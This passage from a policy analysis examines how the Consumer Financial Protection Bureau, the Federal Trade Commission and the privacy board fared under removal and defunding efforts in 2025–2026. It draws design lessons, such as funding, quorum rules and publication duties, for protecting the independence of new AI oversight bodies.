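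In February 2025 Trump dismissed the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and put Russell Vought, who also runs the White House budget office, in charge. Vought told staff to stop nearly all work and informed the Federal Reserve that he would not take the bureau's next payment. In April, officials sent dismissal notices to about 1,500 of the bureau's roughly 1,700 employees. In July Congress cut the cap on the bureau's annual funding from 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, to 6.5%, or from about $820 million to about $445 million. The cut was part of a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate.

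The statute did help in court. Employees' unions and consumer groups argued that the administration was abolishing a body that only Congress could abolish, and a district judge blocked the dismantling in March 2025 and later the mass dismissals. An appeals panel ruled for the administration in August, but the full appeals court set that decision aside in December and agreed to rehear the case. Later that month the district judge rejected a Justice Department theory that the Federal Reserve had no earnings from which it could lawfully pay the bureau. Vought asked for money again in January 2026.

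The bureau's statute kept most of its staff on the payroll for many months longer than Vought wanted, but it could not make him give them work. The bureau also dropped many of the lawsuits the previous director had brought. The US institute has no statute, so its staff had no comparable legal claim when officials halted its reports in 2026.

**The Federal Trade Commission and *Trump v. Slaughter*.** The commission has five seats, with seven-year terms and no more than three members from one party. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, a president may remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*, and Congress relied on the ruling when it designed other commissions.

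Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without alleging any of those faults. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, won in the lower courts. In September the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that she must stay out of office while it considered the case. It agreed to examine whether the legal limit on removal is constitutional and whether a court can reinstate an official who was unlawfully removed.

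At the hearing that December, most of the justices seemed inclined to side with Trump. A ruling for him on the first question would remove the main legal protection of many commissions. A ruling for him on the second would weaken any protections that remained valid, since a dismissed commissioner might receive back pay but not return to her seat. Defenders of the 1935 ruling argue that Congress has long been free to limit the president's control over some decisions. Trump's lawyers answer that the Constitution gives the president all executive power, so voters must be able to hold him responsible for everyone who uses it. In May 2025, the Court had suggested that it would treat the Federal Reserve differently because of its unusual structure and history.

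Even a complete victory could not have restored the time Slaughter lost or undone the votes taken without her. Only two members of the five-seat commission voted on its draft AI policy statement in July 2026.

| Measure | Privacy board | Consumer bureau | Federal Trade Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Intact | Intact, partly because courts intervened | Intact |
| Legal duty | Intact on paper | Intact on paper, widely unenforced | Intact |
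| Function | Mostly stopped for lack of a quorum | Badly reduced | Continues, with a different agenda |
| Capacity | One member of five after January 2025 | Funding ceiling cut by almost half, staff kept on by court order | Opposition seats emptied |
| Independence | Mostly lost | Lost, under the White House budget director | Mostly lost |

Existence, the measure Kaufman and Lewis used, was the only one that held up fully in all three cases. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledged that a government can end an agency in practice by withholding money. They left such cases out, partly because they thought them rare and expected formal closure to follow. Neither assumption looks safe after 2025. If researchers repeat these studies with newer data, they may count the bureau and the board as survivors.

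### Design features linked to survival

Drafters of new AI bodies can choose from several protections, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Fixed terms and seats for both parties are the traditional way to protect an agency from the president. Carpenter and Lewis report that Lewis's other work found some insulated agencies lasted longer than agencies without such protection. But those data end in 1997, and presidents in that period mostly respected limits on removing officials. Since 2025, fixed terms have failed to protect members of the privacy board and the trade commission. Notice requirements have not worked well either. A 2022 law requires presidents to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025 without doing so. That September a judge found he had broken the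 law but declined to reinstate them.

If a body needs a quorum to act, removing a few members can shut it down, as happened to the privacy board. Drafters could reduce this risk by letting staff publish routine results without a vote.

Dedicated funding seems to help an agency survive less than one might expect. Lewis found no statistically significant survival advantage for agencies with a separate line in the federal budget. The result was the same using the size of an agency's budget at its creation. A budget line offers weak protection because Congress can cut it every year. The consumer bureau's funding was much better protected, and Congress could not close the bureau by simply failing to pass a budget. But a director could still refuse the money, and Congress could still lower the funding ceiling by simple majority. Automatic quarterly payments that did not require the director's request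 would close the first of these gaps.

None of these studies measures whether a duty to publish helps an agency survive. The best support for the idea comes from Lowande and Poznansky, who class releasing secret information among the acts that successors can't easily reverse. Publishing on a fixed date also lets outsiders notice at once if publication stops.

The monthly jobs report from the Bureau of Labor Statistics withstood political displeasure, but a lapse in funding left a gap in its data. In August 2025, hours after a weak report, Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner partway through her four-year term. Staff still published the next report on schedule. The report was protected by its strict timetable and its powerful readers, since investors, employers and the Federal Reserve would have objected immediately to a delay. During the government shutdown that autumn, however, nobody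 carried out the October survey of households, so there is no official US unemployment rate for October 2025.

Outside users may be the best protection, since they can lobby, sue and vote. *Policy networks and the US congressional efforts to terminate four*... compares four federal agencies that Congress tried to abolish in the 1980s and 1990s. The National Endowment for the Arts survived, while the Office of Technology Assessment and two transport regulators did not. The article attributes the difference partly to an active network of organisations around the endowment, which produced political support when Congress threatened it. This is weak evidence, because only one of the four agencies survived and it differed from the others in many ways. For instance, the endowment gave grants to people across the country, while the technology office wrote reports for members of Congress.

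*Persistent unilateral action* similarly finds, using a formal model, that a president's unilateral action can last if it strengthens the groups that want it and so softens opposition by the time a successor takes office. The duty to report training runs did the reverse, because it burdened a few wealthy companies and gave nobody outside government a use for the reports.

Users don't always succeed, however. Thousands of companies transfer personal data from Europe to the US under an agreement that the European Commission approved in 2023, partly because the privacy board had a role in checking US surveillance. These companies had an interest in a working board, but the administration still removed its members. Most of the companies depended on the agreement rather than on the board's reports, so they had little reason to fight for the board as long as European courts left the agreement in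 place.

The developers whose models the US institute tests are its keenest users, and OpenAI spoke up for it in 2026. Developers benefit from private testing whether or not anyone publishes the results, so they can defend the institute's existence and budget without caring much about its reports. To stay independent, the institute needs defenders who rely on its published findings, such as hospitals and banks choosing a model, insurers pricing the risk, or state officials checking a developer's claims.
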